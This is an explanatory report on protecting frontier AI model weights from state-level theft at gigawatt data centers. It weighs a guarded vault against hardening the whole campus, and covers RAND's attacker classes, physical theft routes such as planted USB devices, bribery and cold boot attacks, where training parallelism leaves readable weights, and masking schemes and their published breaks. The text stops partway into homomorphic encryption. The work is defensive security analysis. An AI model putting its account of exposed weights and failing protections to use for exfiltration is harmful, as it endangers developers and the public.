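# Guarding a small vault for model weights or the whole campus at gigawatt AI sites

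## What are the two designs, and what are they meant to stop?

A trained AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. Companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, therefore try to protect the weights from theft. The most dangerous thieves they plan for are the intelligence services of powerful states. Much of the defence is software, but some of it depends on where companies put guards, reinforced walls and entry searches.

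Suppose a company trains its next model on a campus of several buildings that together draw a gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. It can build one vault, a small guarded room or building apart from the main computing halls, for the stored copies of the weights and the keys that decrypt them. The halls then get good commercial security, with fences, cameras, badge readers and guards. Or the company can harden the whole campus, giving every computing hall the kind of protection that governments give to rooms where people handle secret intelligence. It could also choose a design in between, such as hardening only the buildings used for training.

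### Weights, keys and chips

To train a model, a company needs its training state, which consists of the weights, some bookkeeping, and running values kept by the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights after each batch of data. Hardware fails often in a long training run, so the software regularly saves a copy of the training state, called a checkpoint, to storage. A thief who takes a checkpoint gets the weights and the saved values needed to continue training them.

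The arithmetic happens in accelerators, chips such as GPUs or Google's TPUs. Each accelerator has its own fast memory in the same package (accelerator memory, or HBM), which holds the weights while the chip works on them. A company can encrypt the weights in storage, making them unreadable without the encryption key, a short secret number. The key needs as much protection as the weights, and its shortness makes it harder to protect in one respect. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND that supplied most of this field's vocabulary, discusses attacks that pick up a machine's electrical or radio emissions from outside. Many experts think such leaks are too slow to extract a whole model, but they are fast enough to extract a key.

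A thief can use stolen weights almost at once. According to RAND, the thief needs only two other things. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND put in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The other is the architecture, the arrangement of the model's layers, which the thief may be able to work out from the structure of the weights. Training the same model from scratch costs far more. RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Whoever holds the weights can also remove the developer's safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights.

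Accelerator memory keeps its contents only while it has power, so someone who pulls an accelerator from its rack and takes it away does not get the model. "Cold boot" attacks are an exception in principle. RAND describes an attacker freezing a computer's ordinary memory with liquid nitrogen, restarting the machine with special software and reading what remains. But one accelerator usually holds only part of a large model, and the greater worry in a computing hall is a running machine with an attacker's device attached. Storage drives keep their contents without power, so a thief who takes a drive holding an unencrypted checkpoint can read the whole checkpoint.

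The size of frontier weights helps the defender, because they take up terabytes and nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the ideas behind a model, which are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. A vault for weights makes sense only because a company can gather them onto a few secured servers, which it cannot do with what its researchers know.

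### The attacker

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level to match each one.

| Attacker class | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person with limited skills, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2, opportunistic professional | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
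| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or a single employee with access | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4, a leading state's standard operation | 100 people from varied professions, one year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5, a leading state's top priority | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

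An OC5 operation also has legal cover, the ability to intercept communications, and infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. Only a handful of these operations run at any time. OC4 operations are far more common. By RAND's definition, the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 a year, so a company with a frontier model should treat them as routine.

The assurance weakens at the higher security levels. RAND defines an SL3 system as one that can likely stop an OC3 attacker, but an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach and expected that achieving it would take help from the national security agencies. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security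 specialists from AI companies, data center operators and government, which wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In March the group set out a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which uses RAND's description of the top attacker almost unchanged. Supporters of the vault and supporters of the hardened campus both have this attacker in mind.

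RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign intelligence service working in secret. It expects defense to be significantly harder if the campus is in a country whose own government is willing to use its powers to get the weights.

### The physical routes

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights or get closer to them. Seven are forms of unauthorised physical access, and several others depend on people with a legitimate reason to be on the site. For each class of attacker, RAND's experts scored each of the 38 from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 percent), in steps of 20 percentage points.

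| Route | What the attacker does | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Breaks in, or walks in as a cleaner, technician or client | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Planted device | Leaves a doctored USB stick or cable for staff to plug in | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Devices elsewhere | Gets at a staff laptop or phone in a home, hotel or airport | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Locks and cameras | Exploits flaws in the digital systems that control the doors | 1 | 3 | 5 |
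| Protected hardware | Extracts data from a device built to resist tampering | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | Sends a trained team, with violence if needed | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | Seizes the site by force | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Vendors | Works through a supplier that has access | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bribery | Pays an insider to cooperate | 4 | 4 | 5 |

These numbers are rough averages of expert opinion, which varied widely on the physical routes. An attack counts as a success even if it only brings the thief closer to the weights. The hypothetical victim is an average technology company with only basic (SL1) security, so the scores don't forecast the outcome of an attack on a vault or a hardened hall. For the row on protected hardware, however, RAND told the experts to assume that the defence was in place, and they still gave a top-priority state operation about an even chance of getting through.

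Attackers have used most of these routes before. Attackers posing as night janitors installed keystroke recorders at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. In 2008, malicious software entered the US Defense Department's networks from a USB device that someone had found in a parking lot on a base in the Middle East. The best-known contractor case is Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear program. According to press reports that RAND cites, its planners set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the Natanz enrichment plant with a USB device.

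Attacks by force are rarer. Robbers in Chicago incapacitated the guard at a data facility and took server equipment, in the fourth break-in there within two years. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers entered data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes how Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. Drone strikes are not a means of theft, but these show that states now treat commercial data centers as targets.

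Covert attacks matter more than violent ones in choosing between the two designs. An intruder who spends a few minutes beside a machine can steal data without carrying anything out, by attaching a device that waits until a legitimate user unlocks the data and then records the password or copies what appears. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer. RAND therefore warns that encryption alone does not stop an attacker who can touch the hardware. A defender has to keep unvetted people from touching any machine that handles unencrypted weights, and inspect those machines often enough to find anything left behind.

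### The case for the vault

Guarding, inspecting and vetting all get harder as floor area and headcount grow. A vault can have one entrance, guards who recognize everyone who belongs there, and staff who can open up every machine on a schedule without halting a training run worth millions of dollars a day. These measures are impossible or very expensive on a campus full of electricians, cooling engineers, delivery drivers and technicians swapping failed parts.

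Thiergart argued that more complex systems give attackers more to target, so reaching SL5 requires radically reducing complexity. The number of people matters as much as the number of machines. Some experts RAND interviewed said weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

A vault also addresses the serious risk of forgotten copies of the weights. Researchers make temporary copies and training runs leave old checkpoints behind, and the security team may not know they exist. RAND's experts gave both classes of state attacker a better than 80 percent chance of exploiting such copies at a company with basic security. Requiring every stored copy to be kept in the vault improves security, whatever the company decides about its halls.

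The published design closest to the vault is the facility described in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a purpose-built SL5 site for running trained models. RAND considers it buildable now with proven technology and recommends it for national security and emergency response. The tradeoffs are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Because the facility is a complete small data center with its own accelerators rather than a strongroom beside somebody else's cluster, it supports the idea of a small secure site but doesn't show that a vault can protect a large training run.

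### The case for the campus

Supporters of whole-campus hardening argue that protection must cover every area where the weights are readable, even if that is inconvenient. If a hall contains readable weights, an attacker has no reason to go near the vault, and money spent on the vault's walls protects only a copy the attacker does not need. Thiergart and colleagues call for tamper protection on the accelerators themselves because data sits there unencrypted during computation.

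*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the campus position. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured a data center with former special forces operators. They agree with the vault's supporters that size and complexity give a data center many points of entry, but they conclude that the United States may need to start building a fully secure gigawatt-scale site, with security designed in from the start. IAPS likewise finds that including protection from the outset is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only way.

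Harris and Harris base part of their case on sabotage rather than theft. One special forces operator estimated that a strike on a key component of a data center would cost under $20,000, and the site's own security lead expected recovery to take at least six months. Harris and Harris summarize this as a $2 billion facility put out of action for over six months on a budget of $20,000 to $30,000. They redacted the method, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. If it is roughly right, a vault would save the checkpoints but leave the company with nowhere to use them. That is a good reason to protect a campus, but it is separate from keeping weights secret and calls for different measures.

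### Three things called an enclave

Arguments about the two designs often confuse two meanings of "enclave". In ordinary speech, a secure enclave is a guarded room, described above as a vault. In the draft SL5 standard, a Weight Enclave is an isolated zone of a computer network that contains every system with direct access to the protected weights, including the systems that train the model. It must sit within a single physical facility and inside a Red Zone, the draft's term for a physically hardened area where protected information may be processed or stored. A Weight Enclave could therefore fill an entire hall or more, so weights that "stay in the enclave" are not necessarily kept in a small room.

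Chip designers use "enclave" for something far smaller, a protected region inside a processor. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses it in that sense in a white paper on confidential inference. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes the GPU version, in which hardware firewalls block the host computer and its administrators from accessing part of the accelerator's memory, and the weights travel there encrypted. The less ambiguous name is trusted execution environment, or TEE, and running work inside TEEs is called confidential computing. Using "vault" for the room, "Weight Enclave" for the network zone and "TEE" for the region in the chip distinguishes the three.

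### What the choice depends on

The choice between the two designs depends first on where readable weights are while the campus is running. If they never leave the vault, guarding it closes most physical routes to them, and hardening the halls would add little protection against theft. If training spreads them across accelerators in every hall, the choice also depends on whether a chip can protect its contents from someone who has physical possession of it.

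NVIDIA describes an arrangement in which a model's owner keeps exclusive control of the weights even when the model runs on a customer's premises. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that makers of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. Chips that could withstand physical attack by a state laboratory would let a company combine a vault with ordinary halls. Without them, every hall that holds readable weights needs the same protection as the vault.

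## Where are the weights while a model is being trained?

During training, the weights sit in readable form in the accelerators of every hall that takes part in the run. Engineers today decide how many complete copies exist, and how finely to divide each one, based on speed. Those decisions also determine how much a thief could get from one chip, server or rack.

### One training step

Training repeats a short cycle hundreds of thousands of times or more. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) describes the steps. In the forward pass, the model reads a batch of text and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the software traces the errors back through every layer to work out how each weight should change, which takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. A small update then changes the weights.

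Every part of the cycle uses the weights. A layer is mostly a large table of weights, W. In the forward pass the accelerator multiplies the layer's input x by this table to get the output, y = Wx. In the backward pass it receives a list g, which gives the effect of each number in y on the final error. It multiplies g by W again (with rows and columns swapped) to produce the matching list for the layer before. It also combines g with x to get the gradient, which shows how the error depends on each weight in W. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average gradient, and v, the average squared gradient. Leaving out some small corrections, its update is

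W ← W − η · m / (√v + ε)

where η sets the size of the step and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An accelerator therefore reads each weight at least twice per step, and the update rewrites it once.

The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, has 375 billion parameters (in effect, weights). Its pre-training took 450,000 steps, each on about 34 million tokens.

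Verma and Drean note that the processor cores and the accelerator memory hold all these numbers unencrypted, even when NVIDIA's confidential computing is switched on.

### Dividing the model among accelerators

A frontier model's training state is too big to fit on one accelerator, and training on one would be far too slow. Engineers divide the work across many accelerators, usually by combining several methods.

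In data parallelism, each worker has its own copy of the model and processes a share of the batch of text, and the workers combine their gradients before the update. Tensor parallelism splits each table of weights across several accelerators, which work on the same layer together. In pipeline parallelism, each accelerator holds a run of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next. Expert parallelism suits "mixture-of-experts" models, whose layers contain many small sub-networks (experts), of which each token uses only a few. Different accelerators hold different experts, and the software sends each token to the accelerators that hold the experts it uses.

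Fully sharded training is a version of data parallelism that saves memory. Each accelerator permanently stores only a small share of the weights, gradients and optimizer values. To compute each layer, the accelerators exchange weights until each has the ones it needs, and each then discards the weights it received. They gather every layer again in the backward pass.

| Method | What one accelerator stores | What it receives during a step |
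|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | The whole model | Other workers' gradients |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Intermediate results, no further weights |
| Pipeline parallelism | All of a few layers | Intermediate results from neighbouring layers |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in each layer | The tokens those experts must process |
| Fully sharded training | A sliver of everything | Every layer in turn, in both passes |

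Under fully sharded training, an accelerator never holds more than a small part of the model at once, but a device that recorded everything arriving at it could collect the entire model. Listing what each accelerator stores would therefore understate how exposed the weights are.

Real runs combine these methods. *K2-Horizon* describes training its 375-billion-parameter model with tensor and expert parallelism across the eight accelerators inside each server, and fully sharded training across all the servers. Each accelerator receives about an eighth of every layer, and the eight together handle the complete model in every forward and backward pass. A thief who could read one server's accelerators for long enough would therefore get all the weights.

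The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a very different layout for an unrelated model with 1.04 trillion parameters. It uses 16 pipeline stages and divides the experts in each stage 16 ways, so one replica spans 256 accelerators in 32 servers. During pre-training, the long first phase of training on ordinary text, each server holds about a thirty-second of the model and does not need the rest. To steal the whole model, a thief would have to reach all 32 servers or their counterparts in other replicas.

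A thief copying a fully sharded run would not have to record every layer in the same step. The weights change at every step, but later in a run they change slowly. After pre-training, the K2-Horizon team averaged four checkpoints saved 1,500 steps apart and continued training from the average. Layers recorded hours apart would probably fit together well enough to give a working model, though averaging whole checkpoints does not test this directly.

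### How few machines hold a complete copy

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up 2 TB when each is stored at 16 bits, or two bytes. During training, the gradients take another two bytes per parameter, and the optimizer takes 12 more, according to *Miles v0.1* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a report on software for the later stages of training. Four of those 12 bytes hold a more precise 32-bit "master" copy of each weight, and the two averages kept by the Adam optimizer take four each. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 TB of training state.

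The optimizer keeps a master copy of the weights because many updates are too small to register in a 16-bit number. The training state therefore contains the weights twice, so a thief who gets only the optimizer's part still has the model.

Engineers often reduce these figures. For example, Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, store Adam's averages at 16 bits. They put a full training checkpoint for Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, at around 28 TB, or about ten bytes per parameter.

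NVIDIA lists 288 GB of memory for each of its current Rubin accelerators and 20.7 TB for a rack of 72. It also sells the chips in servers of eight.

| Rubin hardware | Accelerator memory | 2 TB of weights | 16 TB of training state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 288 GB | 14 percent | 2 percent |
| Server with eight | 2.3 TB | One complete copy | 14 percent |
| Rack with 72 | 20.7 TB | Ten complete copies | One complete copy |

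Seven accelerators can hold the weights, and a single rack can hold the whole training state with almost 5 TB left for intermediate results. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a larger model with 2.8 trillion parameters, whose weights need 5.6 TB at 16 bits and fit in three eight-accelerator servers. NVIDIA bases its training projections on a model with ten trillion parameters. That model's weights would take 20 TB and barely fit in one rack, while its training state would need eight racks.

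A thief who only wants to run the model needs less. Developers often compress weights to 8 or 4 bits for everyday use. At 4 bits, a trillion-parameter model takes about half a terabyte, and two Rubin accelerators could just hold it. Feng and Bertoncini needed four servers to run Kimi K3 at 16 bits. A version with most of its weights at 4 bits fits on one server, though it runs better on two.

Weights are also held outside the accelerators, in the ordinary memory of the servers that control them. A Rubin rack has up to 54 TB of this memory. Feng and Bertoncini keep the master weights and Adam's averages in ordinary memory to save accelerator memory. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a model with 129 billion parameters, and allots about 2 TB of ordinary memory in one eight-accelerator server to the 32-bit weights, gradients and optimizer values. Attackers freeze ordinary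 memory in the cold boot attacks that RAND describes, so these copies give them more targets in a hall.

### How many copies a large run keeps

If one rack can hold the training state, a company could in principle train in one rack, but it uses thousands because training requires so much arithmetic. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on optimizers, works through an idealised version of Kimi K2's training on 2,048 NVIDIA H100 accelerators. Each training step takes about 6 × N × B operations, where N is the number of parameters that each token uses (32 billion here) and B is the number of tokens in the batch (67 million), for a total of about 1.3 × 10¹⁹. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the paper assumes that training achieves 40 percent of that. At that rate, a step takes about 16 seconds, and the 15.5 trillion tokens of Kimi K2's pre-training take about six weeks.

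The smallest cluster the Kimi K2 layout allows has 256 accelerators and one replica of the model. By the same calculation, it would need about 11 months to finish training. The cluster of 2,048 finishes sooner because it has eight replicas working on different text. Adding replicas is the usual way to use more accelerators to speed up a run.

A gigawatt campus can hold many more replicas. NVIDIA plans for 40,000 Rubin accelerators per 100 megawatts, or 400,000 per gigawatt. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server maker Supermicro, puts 1,152 in each 5-megawatt unit, or about 230,000 per gigawatt. A training run that used the whole campus and spread each replica over 256 accelerators would keep between 900 and 1,600 replicas, or between 3,200 and 5,600 with one replica per rack.

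Batch size limits the number of replicas. Each replica needs at least one sequence of text to work on, and Kimi K2's batches contained about 16,000 sequences. A replica split into a pipeline needs many more than one, because its later stages sit idle until work reaches them. A company using a whole gigawatt would have to use larger batches or spread each replica over more accelerators. A fair estimate for a trillion-parameter model is several hundred to a few thousand replicas.

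Fully sharded training can cut the number of stored copies to one per cluster by sending the weights around the network in every step. If a campus-wide run used the K2-Horizon layout, there would be one stored copy, but some 29,000 to 50,000 servers would each handle the complete model. This is harder to defend than a thousand replicas finely divided among racks, because a thief could eventually collect the whole model from any one of those servers. The number of copies is therefore a poor measure of risk without the number of machines a thief has to reach to assemble one.

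### Reinforcement learning

After pre-training, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as fixing software, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Each attempt requires a group of accelerators to run the complete model. As training changes the weights, those accelerators need updated copies.

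In one run of this kind, Chen and colleagues trained GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, on 64 NVIDIA GB300 accelerators, using half for generating and half for training. The generating half consisted of eight groups of four accelerators, and each group held a complete copy of the weights compressed to 8 bits. The training half held one complete copy at 16 bits. The run therefore had nine complete copies, or one for about every seven accelerators, compared with one for every 256 in Kimi K2's pre-training.

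By default, the software sends out new weights after every training step. The typical step took 263 seconds, so each generating group could receive a new copy of the model about every four and a half minutes.

The optimizer values did not fit in the training accelerators because each accelerator's share was about 279 GB. The software kept them on drives inside the servers and loaded them piece by piece during the update. Unless the company encrypts those drives, a thief who took eight sets of them would have the full 32-bit master weights.

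Moving a whole model this often is practical on current networks. In tests on H100 clusters with 32 training servers and 32 generating servers, Chen and colleagues updated a one-trillion-parameter model in 53 seconds by broadcasting the weights, and in 7 seconds by writing them directly into the receiving machines' memory. They also offer a method for machines without a fast shared network, in which the trainer publishes only the changed bytes and each generating machine applies them to its own checkpoint. This reduces traffic but leaves a complete saved copy of the model with every generating machine.

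According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, the same machines switched between generating and training, and the training weights moved to ordinary memory while generation ran. To refresh the generating copies, the software broadcast all the weights to every machine, one parameter at a time, and each machine kept only the part it needed. The developers accepted moving several times more data than necessary because this method was simpler and, in practice, faster, with a full update taking less than 30 seconds. This matters for security because a server that handled a thirty-second of the model during pre-training received all the weights in every round of reinforcement learning.

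On a gigawatt campus, reinforcement learning produces far more copies of the weights than pre-training. If half the accelerators generate attempts, and each eight-accelerator server in that half holds one copy of a trillion-parameter model, those servers alone hold between 14,000 and 25,000 complete copies.

Developers sometimes train only a small set of additional weights, called adapters, and leave the original model unchanged. Chen and colleagues did this for Kimi K3 because full training would not fit on their cluster. The generating machines then need updates only to the adapters, but they still need the original model to produce anything.

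### Training across several sites

Ordinary data parallelism requires all the replicas to exchange gradients in every step, which is difficult between distant sites. A family of methods based on DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication) lets groups of machines work separately for longer. As *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) describes the method, each worker receives a copy of the model, trains it for H steps on its own data, and then reports how far its weights have moved. A worker here can be an entire site. With M workers, the combined update is

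Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

where θ_old is the set of shared weights that everyone started from and θ_m is the set that worker m ended with. A second optimizer uses Δ to produce new shared weights, and the cycle starts again. Communicating once every H steps cuts the total traffic by a factor of H.

Every worker in the formula needs a complete θ_m, which suggests that the number of copies will not fall. It does not fall in the most developed version, which Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They divide a cluster into independent "learners" so that a hardware failure in one does not stop the others. If the full cluster has room for R replicas, each of the M learners gets R/M of them. With eight learners, a cluster of 1,600 replicas has 200 per learner and still 1,600 in total.

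The method also adds copies. A central "syncer", which runs on ordinary processors, keeps its own set of the shared weights, and after each step the software copies the learner's updated model into the ordinary memory of its servers. Two sites running one fully sharded job could keep a single stored copy between them, but two learners and a syncer need at least three.

Douillard and colleagues also tested "scavenging", in which a run borrows spare machines while they are available. Their runs went from four learners to as many as 16. If the borrowed machines are at other sites, each site receives a complete, current copy of the model, possibly for only part of the day.

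In one comparison, the method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism, with about the same model quality. But a complete set of weights still leaves each learner every 24 steps, because the software divides the weights into 24 fragments and exchanges one per step. For a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, each fragment is about 83 GB, and any cap on outbound traffic would have to allow that much per step.

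Low-communication training has mostly worked at modest sizes. Douillard and colleagues matched ordinary training on models with up to 9 billion parameters. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DiLoCoX*, trained a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1-gigabit-per-second network. They added pipeline parallelism, which splits a copy of the model across several machines, but those machines together still hold the full copy. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance of these methods, cites evidence that they work better as models grow, which is some reason to expect them to spread to frontier models. A company that adopted them would have more sites to protect.

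### What the arithmetic forces, and what is habit

An accelerator needs the weights for the part of the model it is training, even if a central store sends them as needed. Together, the machines in a run hold or receive at least one complete copy of the model. Finishing a frontier run in months rather than decades takes far more accelerators than would fit in a guarded room. So a vault can contain the weights during training only if it is a hardened hall that houses all the training accelerators.

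Much of the rest is habit, since a company doesn't have to give every server access to the whole model, broadcast all the weights to machines that need a fraction of them, or leave optimizer values on local drives. It could use pipeline and expert parallelism so that no single rack holds a complete copy. A trillion-parameter model spread over 256 accelerators, as in Kimi K2's pre-training, would occupy about four Rubin racks.

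These choices slow training. The K2-Horizon team avoided pipelines because the idle time outweighed the memory savings, and Kimi K2's developers divided the experts as little as they could because wider splits slowed the run. Splitting the weights also adds only modest security when the missing parts are in the next racks, behind the same door and guards. Reinforcement learning removes much of that security gain, because a compressed copy easily fits in one server and generation is fastest when the copy stays together.

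A company has more freedom over which halls take part in a training run. A hall doesn't need the weights if it does no training, generates no attempts for reinforcement learning and stores no checkpoints. If a run fits in two of six halls, the company can keep the model out of the other four, provided the machines that generate the attempts are also in those two.

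## Could the weights stay in a vault while outside accelerators do the work?

Current training software spreads readable weights through the halls. A company might try instead to keep the model in a vault and send the accelerators only what each calculation needs, perhaps disguised or encrypted. Researchers have built working systems like this, but none would let a company train a frontier model in ordinary halls without exposing the weights. Some send out readable weights, some protect something other than the weights, and some are thousands of times too slow.

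### Streaming the weights from a central store

Cerebras makes processors from whole silicon wafers. In 2021 it announced weight streaming, a way to train models too large for a wafer to hold (HPCwire, *Wafer Scale to 'Brain-Scale'*, 2021). Normally the weights stay on the processor, and each layer's intermediate results, called activations, flow through. In weight streaming, the activations stay and the weights flow through.

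*Training Giant Neural Networks Using Weight Streaming on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Systems*, by Cerebras engineers Hall, Schreiber and Lie, describes a system in which a central store holds all the weights and optimizer values. The store sends out the weights one layer at a time, and a network of switches copies them to every processor. Each processor applies them to its own share of the batch and keeps the resulting activations. In the backward pass, the store sends every layer again in reverse order, and the processors send back gradients. The switches add up the gradients on the way, so the store receives only one total for each layer, which it uses to update the weights.

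This looks much like a vault with ordinary halls around it. The store can be physically small. Hall and colleagues allow 20 bytes per parameter, or 20 TB for a one-trillion-parameter model, which is less than half the ordinary memory in one Rubin rack. Cerebras offered stores of up to 2.4 petabytes, which it considered enough for 120 trillion parameters.

The connection has to be fast. The trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB at 16 bits, and the store sends it twice per step. If a step takes ten seconds, each replica must receive

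2 × 2 TB / 10 s = 400 GB/s

The switches copy the weights, so the store sends a single 400 GB/s stream however many replicas there are. The gradients return only once, but at 32 bits, which adds another 400 GB/s in the other direction. A Cerebras CS-2, the machine in the paper, can take in 150 GB/s, so a step would last at least 27 seconds. A company could overcome this limit with faster links.

The security problem is harder to fix. A company can encrypt the cables, but each processor has to decrypt the weights before using them. In the Cerebras design, a core starts multiplying as soon as a weight arrives. Someone who could read the weights reaching one processor would collect the whole model in a single forward pass, which takes about five seconds at this rate. Fully sharded training has the same weakness. Streaming also rules out a useful defence for the vault, an outbound cap (a hardware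 limit on how much data can leave per second), because the complete model has to leave twice in every step.

Streaming keeps the optimizer values and saved checkpoints out of the halls, which is a good reason to use a central store. But the halls still need protection during training.

### Disguising the numbers

Another approach, called masking, gives the outside accelerator altered numbers to multiply, and a trusted processor then corrects the answer. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, used this to hide a user's data from an untrusted GPU. The trusted processor, running in a TEE, adds random numbers r to a layer's input x. The GPU multiplies the sum by the weights W, and the trusted processor subtracts Wr:

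W(x + r) − Wr = Wx

The same trick can hide the weights instead, by adding a table of random numbers R to W. Here are both versions for a layer with four weights, W = [2 1; 1 3] (the semicolon separates the rows), and the input x = (4, 5). The correct output is (13, 19).

| Step | Hiding the input | Hiding the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted side picks random numbers | r = (7, 2) | R = [5 2; 3 8] |
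| Accelerator receives | W and x + r = (11, 7) | W + R = [7 3; 4 11] and x |
| Accelerator returns | (29, 32) | (43, 71) |
| Trusted side works out the correction | Wr = (16, 13) | Rx = (30, 52) |
| Trusted side subtracts | (13, 19) | (13, 19) |

Slalom uses the method in the middle column, so the accelerator has W itself. The method is fast because W doesn't change after training, so the trusted side can compute Wr in advance. Tramèr and Boneh hid the inputs, checked the GPU's answers, and ran image models 4 to 11 times faster than inside the TEE alone. They noted that computing Wr in advance doesn't work during training, because W changes after every batch, and that Slalom does not try to hide the weights from the untrusted processor.

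Later systems kept that limitation. *Privacy and Integrity Preserving Training Using Trusted Hardware* (2021) extends masking to training in a system called DarKnight, which blends several training images together before sending them to the GPUs, but the GPUs still have access to the model. According to a later paper, *DarKnight* (2022), the system is 6.5 times faster on average than training inside a TEE. *SpliTEE* (2026) applies masking to language models, but it hides only the prompts, and the GPU still has access to the weights. These systems protect customers' data from whoever runs the data center, but they don't protect a company's own weights.

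Fully random masks, shown in the right-hand column of the table, hide the weights but save no work. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that calculating Rx takes as much arithmetic as calculating Wx. The trusted side can't calculate Rx in advance, because each input x is new. A vault that used these masks would therefore need as much computing power as the halls outside it.

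Designers therefore use masks with a simple structure. One kind builds R from two tables with only a few columns each. For a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, a full mask requires 64 million multiplications per token, while a mask made from two ten-column tables requires 160,000. Other schemes shuffle or rescale the columns of W. *Amulet* (2025) multiplies each layer's weights on both sides by random tables that the trusted side can undo. *SLIP* (2024) keeps a small but important part of each weight table on the trusted side and sends out the rest.

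Such schemes can be reasonably fast. *SecureInfer* (2025), which also splits the work between a TEE and a GPU, reports 2.06 times the delay of using the GPU alone. The security of these schemes is much less certain. Zhou and colleagues showed that several published masks leave some of W's structure intact. Shuffling and rescaling don't change the direction of each column of W, and a mask built from thin tables disturbs W only in a few directions. Their attack used the remaining structure to build working copies of protected models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They designed a stronger mask that withstood this attack, but they did not test it against an attack made for it and don't claim that it is secure in general.

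Protecting only part of a model also works badly. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested five kinds of design that keep some of a neural network in a TEE, such as its last layers or its largest weights, and leave the rest on a GPU. A thief who combined the exposed part with public models could build copies 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as when the TEE held the whole model. With no protection, the copies were 4.24 times as accurate. Partial shielding therefore left the thief with roughly 85 to 90 percent of the advantage of having the whole model.

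Both studies assume that the victim adapted a public model and that the thief has a copy of that public model. These attacks would be harder against a frontier model trained from scratch, because it has no public original. But Zhang and colleagues trace the weakness to private information spreading through all the weights during training, and in a frontier model every layer is private from the start. Their remedy is to add small private parts to a public model, which would not help a company that trains its own model from scratch.

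The schemes that mask weights also cover only inference, which means running a finished model. In training, the gradient for a layer is computed from its input x and the error signal g. An accelerator that receives both unmasked can work out how the weights are changing, so the trusted side would have to hide x and g as well.

Traffic is another obstacle if the trusted side is a distant vault. Suppose a model has 60 layers and represents each token by 8,000 numbers at 16 bits. A batch of 67 million tokens, the size used in Kimi K2's pre-training, produces about 1 TB of activations per layer. Even with one exchange per layer, the forward pass would send about 64 TB out of the vault and the same amount back. Streaming the weights themselves would take only 2 TB. Published designs avoid this traffic by putting the TEE in the same machine as the GPU. In a data center, that would mean putting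 a trusted processor in every server, where an intruder could reach it.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Whoever has the key can decrypt the result and get the same answer as ordinary arithmetic, apart from small rounding errors in the version used for language models. In principle, the vault could encrypt the weights and keep the key, while the accelerators outside did all the arithmetic without holding any readable weights.

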